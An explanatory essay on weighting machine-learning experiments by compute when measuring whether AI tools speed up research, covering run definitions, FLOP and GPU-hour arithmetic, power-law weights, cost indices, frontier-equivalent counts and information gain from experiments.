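# Weighting machine-learning experiments by compute when comparing research speed

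## What counts as an experiment, and why size matters

Compute weighting means counting each machine-learning experiment according to how much computation it used. In a raw count, every experiment adds one, so a ten-minute test on one chip counts as much as a month-long run on thousands of chips. The choice between the two methods has begun to matter outside the laboratories because developers now cite the number of experiments their researchers run as a sign that AI tools speed up research, as OpenAI did in *Research acceleration* (2026).

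Most of the evidence comes from language models, which are programs that predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Their predictions depend on their parameters, numbers that training adjusts gradually as the model processes a large body of text. Researchers cannot yet derive from theory which design or mixture of text will give the best model, and intuition is a poor guide. For example, Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from a company that builds open models, reports that training on scientific papers does not produce better models and can make small ones worse, although the papers seem like ideal training material. So researchers train models in different ways and compare the results.

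### Runs, experiments, sweeps and ablations

A run is one execution of a training or evaluation job with fixed settings. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this definition in its study of Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, whose logs held 3,534 training runs. The count still depends on which jobs are included. The job log behind *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), a project on code-writing models, lists 554 jobs. Of these, 427 were completed evaluations and 35 were completed training runs; the other 92 failed, or the team cancelled or replaced them. The project therefore made 35 runs if only completed training runs count, 462 if completed evaluations count too, and 554 if every job counts.

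An experiment is one or more runs made to answer one question. Often the runs form a sweep, in which only one or a few settings vary. *The Bicameral Model* (2026), a paper on coupling two language models so that they share internal states, tested 890 layer configurations on an arithmetic task, each for about 17 hours on a single chip. The paper calls these 890 experiments. Calling them 890 runs in one experiment is more useful, since they all bear on the same question, but a developer who follows the paper's usage will report 890 times as many experiments for the same work.

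An ablation is a run that removes or changes one component of a model to see what that component contributes. Hugging Face ran most of its ablations for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 45 billion tokens of text, according to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025). One ablation replaced the standard attention mechanism (the part of the model that relates tokens to one another) with a variant that needs less memory, and the model performed about as well.

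Those ablations were also proxy runs, which are small runs made to predict what a much larger run would show. The best-known case is *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Its researchers predicted from smaller runs that the computing budget of Gopher, an existing large model, would have been better used to train a model a quarter of the size on four times as much text. They then trained that model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher. However, Hugging Face warns that promising results from small ablations sometimes don't hold at full size.

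A frontier-scale run uses compute comparable to that of the developer's largest current model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 chips and lasted 90 to 165 days. An ablation can also be frontier-scale if the developer retrains its largest model with one component changed, but few developers can run many ablations of that size.

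### Measuring the size of a run

The basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Adding up the FLOP in a run gives its compute, a measure of how much calculation it took. For language models there is a short rule, which goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). To make a prediction, the model does about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

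training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) uses the same approximation. An evaluation run makes predictions without adjusting the model, so its factor is about 2.

Applying the rule still requires a number of training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) offers further evidence, from a different dataset, that this ratio gives close to the best model for a given amount of compute. If the ratio stays at 20, tokens grow in proportion to parameters, so compute grows with the square of the number of parameters.

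A small model with 150 million parameters needs 3 billion tokens, so training it takes 6 × 150 million × 3 billion = 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. It has about 667 times as many parameters as the small model and takes about 444,000 times as much compute.

The rule is less accurate for the small model, because the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers, accounts for a larger share of the work in small models than in large ones. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares three compute formulas on the same training data and finds that the exponent linking compute to model quality ranges from 0.065 to 0.074 depending on the formula. That variation matters when fitting curves, but it hardly affects a comparison where the gap is 444,000-fold.

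Developers do not buy FLOP, though. They buy or rent time on chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and a GPU-hour is one such chip in use for one hour, whatever it achieves in that time. What it achieves depends on utilisation, the share of the chip's peak speed that the run actually reaches. To convert one into the other, divide the FLOP by peak speed, by utilisation and by the 3,600 seconds in an hour; multiplying by the rental price then gives the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis, do this with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. With values inside those ranges, the two example runs look like this:

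| | 150 million parameters | 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 3 billion | 2 trillion |
| Compute | 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GPU-hours at 25% utilisation | about 3 | about 1.35 million |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | about $6 | about $2.7 million |

The first run takes one chip a morning, and the second takes a thousand chips eight weeks. Even the second is small for the largest developers. Multiplying the low ends of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 gives 86 million GPU-hours.

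FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars can rank the same runs differently because runs use different chips and use them more or less efficiently. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In its reinforcement learning stage, where the model generates answers and learns from those that prove correct, the chips that update the model sat idle about 75% of the time while other chips finished generating, but the idle time still counted toward GPU-hours. The team also used a different make of chip to generate training data, and reported those hours separately because hours on the two chips are not comparable.

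### Where the compute goes

Research compute is the computing that a developer uses for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving users. Companies rarely disclose how much they use. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates total spending on research and development (R&D) compute and how much of it the final runs can account for.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports of documents that the company had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread in the accounts over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and $5 billion of R&D compute in all. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the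 first quarter of 2025. For GPT-4.5 it multiplied cluster size, duration and price; for the others it estimated FLOP and converted that to dollars. The final runs came to roughly $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending. This share is uncertain because the documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024 and the two-year assumption adds $1 billion to the R&D total.

Denain and Wu had more reliable spending data for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both published accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They compared a year of each company's reported R&D compute spending with the cost of final training runs for models released over a year starting one quarter later, to allow for the lag between training and release. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

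The MiniMax figure is the least certain of the three. About 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to 12.2%, but that is a lower bound because the research behind those models stays in the total. The denominator may also be too low, which would make the share too high. It is $141 million of R&D compute for the first three quarters of 2025 plus the quarter before, but a separate Epoch AI breakdown gives $142 million for the three 2025 quarters alone.

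Measurements from inside two projects point the same way:

| Developer or model | Final runs as a share of the total | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | dollars |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | 22.6% | dollars |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | dollars |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% | GPU-hours |
| Moshi | under 4% | GPU-hours |

In the company figures, the remainder includes synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. Its share of spending also overstates its share of actual computation, because experimental work involves more failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's other R&D work ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs' 9.6% of spending would be about 17.5% of the FLOP, still a small minority. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) attributes the dominance of experiments to the cost of testing whether a new method still works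 at larger scale.

López-Rauhut and colleagues sorted Moshi's experimental runs by size and found that 13% of them used 89% of the compute. Nineteen runs, about one in two hundred, used 30%. The smallest 42% of the runs took less than one GPU-day each and together used very little compute. The 1,472 failed runs used around a tenth of the compute, and so did the 80 ablation runs. Counting Moshi's runs would therefore mostly measure debugging and other small jobs, even though a few hundred large runs used most of the GPU-hours.

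### Why count experiments at all

Experiment counts are available early because logs of runs update every day. A better model may take many months to appear, and even then it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from faster research and how much from more chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. If AI tools write the code and monitor the jobs, the number of experiments per researcher should rise within weeks. Dividing the number after the tools arrived by the number before gives an apparent speed-up.

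There is a decent case that the number of experiments a team runs is informative. In its guide, Hugging Face argues that iteration speed sets successful training teams apart, and that the more ablations a team can run, the more hypotheses it can test. But it also says ablations must be reliable, meaning they can distinguish a better design from a worse one, and a count of experiments doesn't measure that.

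More chips also produce more experiments, with or without AI tools. OpenAI itself gave this caveat when it reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity roughly quadrupled during 2025. The R&D portion grew more slowly because serving users took a larger share than in 2024, but R&D compute spending still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

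Dividing by the number of chips would leave a deeper problem, which is that the things counted differ so much. Suppose a developer's largest model is the 100-billion-parameter one above. In one quarter, its researchers do a sweep of 500 runs on the 150-million-parameter model to find a good learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). They also do one frontier-scale ablation, in which they retrain the large model without one component. The sweep outweighs the ablation 500 to 1 if we count runs, and the two are equal if we count experiments, but the ablation uses almost 900 times as much compute as the sweep, costing $2.7 million against about $3,000. If AI tools doubled the number of small runs and left the ablation unchanged, the number of runs would rise from 501 to 1,001, an apparent twofold speed-up, while total compute would rise by about 0.1%.

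Neither number measures how much the researchers learned. They probably learned little from the five-hundredth learning rate that they hadn't learned from the first fifty, and the ablation, despite the compute it used, answered one question about one component. For some questions, small runs are the better use of compute. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) rests on more than 450 runs with models of up to 1 billion parameters, and argues that a single run with 7 billion parameters would have given too few data points to fit the relationship being studied. A weighting that raises each run's compute to a power between zero and one would fall between the raw count and the total, but the right power depends on how quickly the value of a result grows with the size of the run.

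## Ways of weighting an experiment, and what each does to a measured speed-up

Raising each run's compute to a power gives a whole family of measures. If cᵢ is the compute of run i, the family is

W(α) = Σ cᵢ^α

To calculate W, raise each run's compute to the power α and add up the results for every run in a period. At α = 0 every run adds 1, so W is the number of runs. At α = 1 every run adds its own compute, so W is total compute. At α = 0.5 a run with four times the compute of another counts twice as much. The apparent speed-up is W for a period after AI tools arrived, divided by W for an equally long period before.

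Take an invented developer whose researchers do runs of three sizes. They worked one quarter without AI tools and a later quarter with them:

| Size | GPU-hours per run | Runs before | Runs after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 1,000 | 8,000 | ×8 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 100 | 130 | ×1.3 |
| Large | 50,000 | 4 | 2 | ×0.5 |

Total compute was 310,000 GPU-hours in both quarters. The researchers dropped two large runs, which freed 100,000 GPU-hours, and used those hours for 7,000 extra small runs and 30 extra medium ones.

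Did research speed up? The apparent speed-up is an average of the three changes in the last column, and each change counts according to the share of W that runs of that size had before the tools arrived. Those shares depend heavily on α:

| α | Share of small runs | Share of medium runs | Share of large runs | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.6% | 9.1% | 0.4% | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 43.8% | 43.8% | 12.4% | 4.1 |
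| 0.8 | 11.6% | 46.2% | 42.2% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 3.2% | 32.3% | 64.5% | 1.0 |

At α = 0 the average is 0.906 × 8 + 0.091 × 1.3 + 0.004 × 0.5, or about 7.4, nearly all from the small runs. At α = 1 the average is exactly 1, because the halving of the large runs cancels the increase in smaller runs. As α rises above 1, the average falls towards 0.5, the factor by which the number of large runs changed. At α = 2 it is 0.51.

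So this developer could truthfully report a sevenfold speed-up or none at all from the same logs. An outsider who knows only the 7.4 can't work out the other figures unless the developer also publishes the number of runs of each size.

The lopsided mix in the example is realistic. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes the jobs run on an 800-chip cluster in Japan while a single project was using it to adapt language models for medicine. Jobs on one node (a server with eight chips) made up 76.9% of all jobs but took 1.8% of the GPU-hours. Jobs on 17 or more nodes made up 3.3% of all jobs and took 73.3% of the GPU-hours.

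Their log also shows that the mix of job sizes can change for reasons unrelated to AI tools. From mid-January to early March 2025, the team regularly submitted large jobs to continue training existing models. From mid-February, medium-sized jobs became more frequent, probably because the team was moving on to fine-tuning the trained models for specific tasks. A shift from large jobs to smaller ones tends to produce an apparent speed-up at any α below 1. A developer that adopted AI tools around the time of such a shift could easily, and mistakenly, attribute the speed-up to the tools.

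### Why total compute barely responds to AI tools

Total compute in GPU-hours has a simple upper limit:

total GPU-hours = number of chips × hours in the period × share of time in use

Suppose the invented developer has 160 chips for research. A 13-week quarter has 2,184 hours, so the chips provide 349,440 GPU-hours, of which the researchers use 89%. If AI tools kept every chip busy around the clock, total compute would rise by 13%. To increase it further, the developer would need more chips or would have to take some away from serving users.

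The 1.0 in the last row of the table is therefore weak evidence that the tools achieved nothing. Total compute would be the same even if the tools had helped the researchers choose better experiments or spot mistakes in half the time. Likewise, a developer that reports a large rise in total research compute has mostly acquired more chips.

Weighting experiments by FLOP can show a somewhat larger speed-up than weighting them by GPU-hours, because chips in use rarely run near their peak speed. If AI tools rewrote the training code so that utilisation rose from 25% to 35%, the same chips would do 40% more calculation in the same number of GPU-hours. A total in GPU-hours would not show this gain.

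The most obvious waste is in jobs that use little compute. Konishi and colleagues measured how busy each job kept its GPUs, and the median was 23.4% for single-node jobs and 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 nodes. (A busy GPU can still run well below its peak speed. In a standard training benchmark on the same cluster, the GPUs reached 36% to 41% of their peak.) The small jobs included data preparation and model evaluation, which often kept CPUs and storage busy while the GPUs waited. But single-node jobs took only 1.8% of the GPU-hours, so eliminating their waste would hardly change the cluster's total.

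### Why the weights should be powers

Weighting experiments by a power of their compute is convenient because the apparent speed-up doesn't depend on the unit of compute. Converting GPU-hours to GPU-seconds multiplies every c by 3,600. Each term of W(α) grows by a factor of 3,600^α in both the before and after totals, so the factor cancels in their ratio. The apparent speed-up of 4.1 at α = 0.5 is therefore the same in GPU-seconds, GPU-hours or GPU-years.

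Logarithms are a tempting alternative, since they also shrink the gap between small and large runs. Researchers usually add 1 first, so that a tiny run doesn't get a negative weight. But the weight log(1 + c) gives a different speed-up in each unit. For the invented developer:

| Unit of c | Apparent speed-up with weight log(1 + c) |
|---|---|
| GPU-years | 1.4 |
| GPU-days | 4.4 |
| GPU-hours | 6.4 |
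| GPU-seconds | 7.1 |

The choice of unit has the same kind of effect as α, even though nobody chose it for that purpose. When the unit is very large, c is close to zero for every run, so log(1 + c) is almost equal to c and the sum behaves like total compute. When the unit is very small, the logarithms are all large and differ little in proportion, so the sum behaves like the raw count.

Economists face the same problem when they estimate a policy's effect on an outcome that can be zero, such as earnings. Chen and Roth (2022) proved in *Logs with zeros?* that if the policy moves people from zero to positive earnings, the average effect on log(1 + earnings) can take any size, depending on the unit of money. They also re-estimated results from recent papers in the *American Economic Review* that used a similar transformation. In half of those papers, multiplying the outcome by 100, as in a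 switch from dollars to cents, changed the estimate by more than 100%.

Their problem differs slightly from ours because it concerns averages over people rather than sums over runs, but the cause is similar. Switching to a smaller unit adds roughly the same amount to the logarithm for every person with earnings, or every run that took place, and adds nothing for a person with no earnings or a run that did not take place.

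The economists Thakral and Tô showed that plain logarithms and powers are the only transformations that make regression results independent of the unit. Plain logarithms work in a regression because changing the unit only adds a constant, which the regression absorbs. That constant doesn't cancel in a ratio of sums, so only powers keep such a ratio independent of the unit.

If a run of size c has weight f(c), the ratio of two runs' weights, f(c)/f(d), stays the same under every change of unit only if f(kc)/f(kd) = f(c)/f(d) for every positive k. The only continuous functions that meet this condition are powers of c multiplied by a constant.

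This determines the form of the weight but not the value of α, which depends on how much researchers learn from runs of different sizes.

### FLOP, GPU-hours, model size and dollars

Even with power weights, switching from GPU-hours to FLOP can change the apparent speed-up, because the conversion factor varies between runs, unlike the factor for converting GPU-hours to GPU-seconds.

FLOP comes closest to measuring the calculation itself. *Training compute thresholds*, a report on measuring compute for the EU's AI Act, describes two ways to estimate it. The parameter-based method works from the model and its training data, for example using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The hardware-based method works from the chips and how long they ran. For comparing experiments, I expect the parameter-based method to be safer where it applies, because slow code doesn't affect its estimate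 but inflates the hardware-based one unless someone has measured utilisation. However, the parameter-based method is harder to apply to complex model designs.

GPU-hours are easier to collect because the software that assigns jobs to chips already records them, but they give slow code more weight than fast code. If an engineer makes the code for the small runs twice as fast, each run takes 5 GPU-hours instead of 10. Its weight falls by half at α = 1 and by 29% at α = 0.5, although the researchers learn just as much from it.

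The amount of computation in a GPU-hour also changes with each generation of chips. When Konishi and colleagues planned their cluster, they used BLOOM as a reference, a model with 176 billion parameters whose training took 1.08 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. They expected the newer H100 to process two to three times as much per chip. On that assumption, the same training would take 360,000 to 540,000 GPU-hours on H100s, and at α = 1 it would get a third to a half as much weight.

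Model size is the easiest figure to obtain, but it doesn't reflect how long the training lasted. The SAKURAONE team timed two benchmark jobs whose compute differed far more than their model sizes. One trained a 175-billion-parameter model to a set quality on 256 GPUs in 105 minutes, using about 450 GPU-hours. The other lightly adjusted a 70-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs in 28 minutes, using about 4 GPU-hours. The first model is 2.5 times as large, but its job used nearly 120 times as many GPU-hours.

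Model size is a more sensible weight when developers train every model from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. Compute then grows with the square of model size, so weighting by model size is the same as weighting by the square root of compute (α = 0.5). Someone who uses model size for convenience is also choosing this value of α, perhaps without noticing.

Dollars can cover both different chips and labour, but prices change. If the rental price of a GPU-hour halved between two quarters, identical runs would cost half as much, and at α = 1 the apparent speed-up would be 0.5. A developer that weights by dollars should therefore apply the same prices to both periods.

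The same number of FLOP achieves more in later years, because researchers find ways to train equally good models with less computation. In a 2020 OpenAI analysis, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model from 2012, had halved every 16 months and was 44 times lower by 2020. They suggested treating compute from different years like dollars, which need adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI later distinguished physical FLOP, the operations that chips perform, from effective FLOP, which also reflects better algorithms.

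For measuring how fast research is going, I think a weighted count should use physical FLOP rather than effective FLOP. Effective FLOP also counts gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are a product of research, so using it mixes what the researchers achieved with how much they tried and makes the resulting speed-up hard to interpret. At the rate of efficiency gain that Hernandez and Brown found, the adjustment would add about 14% to the count over a quarter and 68% over a year, although they warned that they had few data points and that other tasks might differ.

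### Converting to a reference chip

Developers often use several kinds of chip at once, and most replace them every few years. To add up their hours, we can express each in hours of one reference chip:

reference hours = Σ hours on chip j × (speed of chip j ÷ speed of the reference chip)

Epoch AI gives the size of whole computing clusters in "H100 equivalents". In its data on chip sales, it similarly adds up different chips by multiplying the number sold of each kind by a rating of its processing performance.

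Suppose the invented developer replaced all its chips between the two quarters with ones 2.5 times as fast, and the table's GPU-hours for the second quarter were measured on the new chips. In hours of the old chip, total compute rises from 310,000 to 775,000. The apparent speed-up rises from 1.0 to 2.5 at α = 1, and from 4.1 to 6.5 at α = 0.5. The speed-up by raw count is still 7.4.

The conversion is correct, since the researchers did use 2.5 times as much compute, but the extra speed came from the faster chips. To see what the AI tools contributed, we would have to remove the chips' effect by dividing by 2.5^α.

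The difficult part is deciding how fast a chip is. Peak speed is easy to look up but can mislead. Denain and Wu note that the H800, a version of the H100 that Chinese developers use, has the same peak speed but slower memory and slower connections between chips, so they assume that training reaches a smaller share of the peak. The peak also depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. For a model trained with 8-bit numbers, they assume a peak about 1.5 times as high, so the same chip could count as 1 reference chip or about 1.5. A developer could avoid most of these problems by timing one of its own typical training jobs on both the chip and the reference chip and using the ratio of the two times.

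### Counting labour as well as compute

Chips are only part of an experiment's cost, and for a small run the researchers' work can cost far more than the computing. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, argues in a 2026 review of capability metrics that measures of spending should ideally count every cost, including that of running experiments. The review is about comparing AI agents with people on a task, but the principle also applies to weighting experiments.

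Suppose compute costs $2 per GPU-hour in both quarters and the AI tools reduce labour costs as follows. The second-quarter labour figures include the price of the tools.

| Size | Compute per run | Labour before | Labour after | Full cost before | Full cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $20 | $300 | $30 | $320 | $50 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $3,000 | $2,500 |
| Large | $100,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $120,000 | $115,000 |

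Weighting each run by its full cost requires choosing which quarter's costs to use. Statistical offices face the same choice when they measure growth in an economy's output while prices are changing, and they have standard formulas for it.

A Laspeyres index values both quarters' runs at the old prices. The first quarter's runs are then worth $1.10 million and the second quarter's $3.19 million, so the apparent speed-up is 2.9. A Paasche index values both at the new prices, which makes them worth $760,000 and $955,000, so the apparent speed-up is 1.26. A Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, √(2.9 × 1.26), or about 1.9.

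The gap arises because small runs grew most in number and also fell most in cost. The 7,000 extra small runs are worth $2.24 million at old prices and $350,000 at new ones. Medium and large runs became only slightly cheaper, so they contribute little to the gap.

Neither set of prices is clearly right. The 2.9 comes from valuing the second quarter's runs at what they would have cost without AI tools, but without the tools nobody would have ordered 8,000 small runs at $320 each, for more than twice the first-quarter budget. Most of those runs were probably worth doing only because they had become cheap. The 1.26 comes from valuing the first quarter's small runs at $50 each, though the researchers had been willing to pay $320. I'd use the Fisher index if I needed a single number, but a developer should publish all three.

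As AI tools reduce the cost of labour, the full cost used in the index at new prices approaches the cost of compute alone. If labour became free, the new prices would be $20, $2,000 and $100,000, the same as the weights at α = 1, and the apparent speed-up would be 1.0 even though the tools did all of the researchers' work. This is a reason to publish the change in spending alongside any such index. In the example, the developer's total cost falls from $1.10 million to $955,000, and its labour cost falls by 30%.

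New kinds of experiment are also hard to include in a cost index. If AI tools make possible a run that no one could have done before, that run has no old price, and the developer has to guess one.

### The frontier-equivalent count

All the measures so far assign the same value to a run of a given size, however large the developer's best model has become. That may be a mistake, because if researchers need to test ideas close to full scale, a run that was large two years ago may be too small to be much use today.

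Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, allow for this in an economic model of AI research. They define the number of near-frontier experiments that a developer can run as

E = x × research compute ÷ frontier training compute

The factor x represents how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a run with a thousandth of the frontier compute is sufficient, x is 1,000. When x is 1, E is the frontier-equivalent count, the number of frontier-scale runs that the research compute is enough for.

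Suppose a frontier-scale run takes the invented developer 50,000 GPU-hours. The developer's frontier-equivalent count is then 310,000 ÷ 50,000 = 6.2 in both quarters. This count is total compute in a different unit, so it stays the same even though the researchers did four such runs in one quarter and two in the other.

The frontier-equivalent count falls whenever frontier-scale runs grow faster than research compute. According to Epoch AI, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. Suppose the developer's frontier-scale runs grow at that rate, to 125,000 GPU-hours after a year, while its research compute doubles to 620,000 GPU-hours. The count then falls to about 5, which implies that research has slowed by 20%, even though its speed has doubled when measured by total compute.

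The same reasoning applies to costs. Whitfill and Wu observe that compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, but that the price of a frontier-scale experiment has risen faster than wages, since each one needs so much more compute. Algorithmic progress doesn't change the count, because it makes research runs and frontier runs more efficient by the same proportion.

A falling count is bad news only if x doesn't rise enough to offset it. If x stays constant, it cancels when we compare two periods. But AI tools might raise x by helping researchers extrapolate better from small runs, and a 25% rise would be enough to offset the fall from 6.2 to 5. Logs don't record x, so we have to estimate it from experiments that compare small runs with large ones.

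### How a developer could inflate each measure

Once developers publish these figures, they have a reason to make them look good. They may also distort the figures by accident, because AI tools change how people run jobs as well as how quickly they work.

The easiest way to inflate a raw count is to split runs. If a developer divides a run with compute c into n equal parts, its weight changes from c^α to n × (c/n)^α, which is n^(1−α) times as much. Only α = 1 is immune. Lengthening runs has the opposite pattern. Training twice as long as necessary multiplies a run's weight by 2^α, which does nothing to the raw count but doubles total compute:

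| α | Effect of splitting every run into ten | Effect of making every run twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ×10 | ×1 |
| 0.5 | ×3.2 | ×1.4 |
| 0.8 | ×1.6 | ×1.7 |
| 1 | ×1 | ×2 |

In practice, lengthening runs is much harder than splitting them, because it needs spare chip time. If the chips are already busy, doubling the length of every run halves the number of runs, so W is no higher at α = 1 and lower at any α below 1. With 11% of its chips idle, the invented developer could raise W by at most 13% at α = 1. A job can also reserve chips and do very little with them, which adds GPU-hours but hardly any FLOP.

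Developers often split runs without meaning to distort the measurement. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), which analyses logs from two clusters, reports that researchers pause long training jobs to adjust settings after a sudden jump in the model's error. If they resume the training as a new job, one run is counted as two. A developer can avoid this by joining the pieces of an interrupted run before counting.

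Crashed runs can distort the count just as much. In those clusters about 40% of jobs failed, but the failed jobs used 10% of the GPU resources. If a developer began to include crashed jobs in the same quarter it adopted AI tools, its raw count would rise by a factor of about 1.7 and its total compute by a factor of about 1.1. On the SAKURAONE cluster, where 16.9% of jobs failed and used 0.3% of the GPU-hours, the raw count would rise by a factor of 1.2 and total compute would barely change.

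Failed jobs don't always use so little compute. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) found that they took 9.3% of GPU time in the Helios clusters but more than a third in Philly. Including Philly's failed jobs would have raised even total compute by at least half.

AI tools could raise or lower the number of crashes. An agent that resubmits a broken job twenty times overnight adds twenty to a count that includes failures. Better code would reduce the count, and it has plenty of room to do so because faulty chips cause few of the failures. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) covers 1.4 million jobs on one system, about a quarter of which failed, and links only 4,322 of those failures to chip errors.

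Counting only the jobs that the log marks as completed would make any measure that gives weight to compute worse. On SAKURAONE, jobs that users cancelled took 73.5% of the GPU-hours. Konishi and colleagues explain that researchers set a generous maximum length for a training run, watch its progress, and stop it once the model has stopped improving or the run has become unproductive, so many of the cancelled runs had already served their purpose. It would be better to count a run if the researchers got a usable result from it, but the log doesn't record that, so someone at the developer has to judge.

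The other measures also have weaknesses. Weighting by model size favours a developer that makes many brief adjustments to its largest model. With full-cost weights, the Laspeyres index usually shows the largest speed-up, so a developer can look faster by publishing only that index. A frontier-equivalent count depends on which run sets the frontier, and it will be too high if a developer divides by the compute of its last released model while its largest is still unreleased.

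## When compute tracks the information an experiment yields

Choosing a weight exponent requires a measure of how much researchers learn from a run. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived one from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. He intended it for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

### Information gain in bits

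Take a question with an unknown answer, θ, such as which of two training recipes gives the better model at full size. Before the experiment, a researcher gives each possible answer a probability. The entropy H measures how uncertain those probabilities leave her: it is 0 if she is sure of the answer and 1 bit if two answers are equally likely. Once she sees the result, y, she updates the probabilities, and on average the entropy falls. The information gain is the size of that average fall:

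information gain = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)]

In words, it is the uncertainty before the experiment minus the uncertainty that the researcher expects to have afterwards, averaged over all the results she might see. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a review of methods for choosing experiments, call this the most commonly used objective in their field. When there are only two possible answers, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is

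H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose the two recipes are equally likely to be better. One is the standard recipe, which already has recorded results at every size, so comparing the two takes only one run with the new recipe. The run identifies the better recipe with probability p. The researcher starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and ends with H(p), so the run yields 1 − H(p) bits of information.

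A small run with p = 0.8 yields 0.28 bits, and a large run with p = 0.95 yields 0.71 bits. If the small run uses 10 GPU-hours and the large one uses 50,000, the large run yields 2.6 times the information with 5,000 times the compute. To weight the two runs in proportion to their information, α must satisfy 5,000^α = 2.6, so α is about 0.11.

This result depends heavily on the accuracy of the small run. If the large run's accuracy stays at 0.95, the implied exponent varies as follows:

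| Accuracy of the small run | Information gain (bits) | Implied α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0003 | 0.92 |
| 0.55 | 0.007 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

The accuracies in the table are invented, though training studies have measured how often small runs pick the right recipe. The table still suggests that one developer may need several exponents, because a small run can easily reveal that a recipe is terrible, but two good recipes may be so close that a small run is little better than a coin toss at choosing between them.

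The information gain from a given amount of compute also depends on what the researcher already knows. If she is 90% sure which recipe is better, the same small run yields 0.10 bits instead of 0.28, and the large run yields 0.30 instead of 0.71.

### Why repeating small runs stops helping

If small runs erred only by chance, for example because each model starts from different random numbers, there would be no reason to do large ones. Five small runs of 10 GPU-hours each would together use 50 GPU-hours and yield 0.76 bits, more than the large run yields from 50,000 GPU-hours.

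But small runs may also err because a recipe can be better for a small model and worse for a large one, in which case every small run tends to point to the same wrong answer. Suppose this happens with one pair of recipes in ten, and that a small run identifies the recipe that is better at small size 87.5% of the time. Its accuracy about full size is still 0.8, because 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8. Repeating the run gradually settles which recipe is better at small size, but that answer holds at full size only nine times in ten, so the information gain can never exceed 1 − H(0.9), or 0.53 bits.

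| Runs | GPU-hours | Bits if small runs err only by chance | Bits if small models misrank one pair in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 small | 10 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 3 small | 30 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 5 small | 50 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 small | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 1 large | 50,000 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

No fixed weight per run can reproduce the last column. With α = 0.11, the exponent that was right for a single small run, a thousand small runs would count as much as 390 large ones, even though they leave the researcher less certain than one large run does. An α of about 0.85 would give the thousand runs the right weight, but a single small run would then count for far too little.

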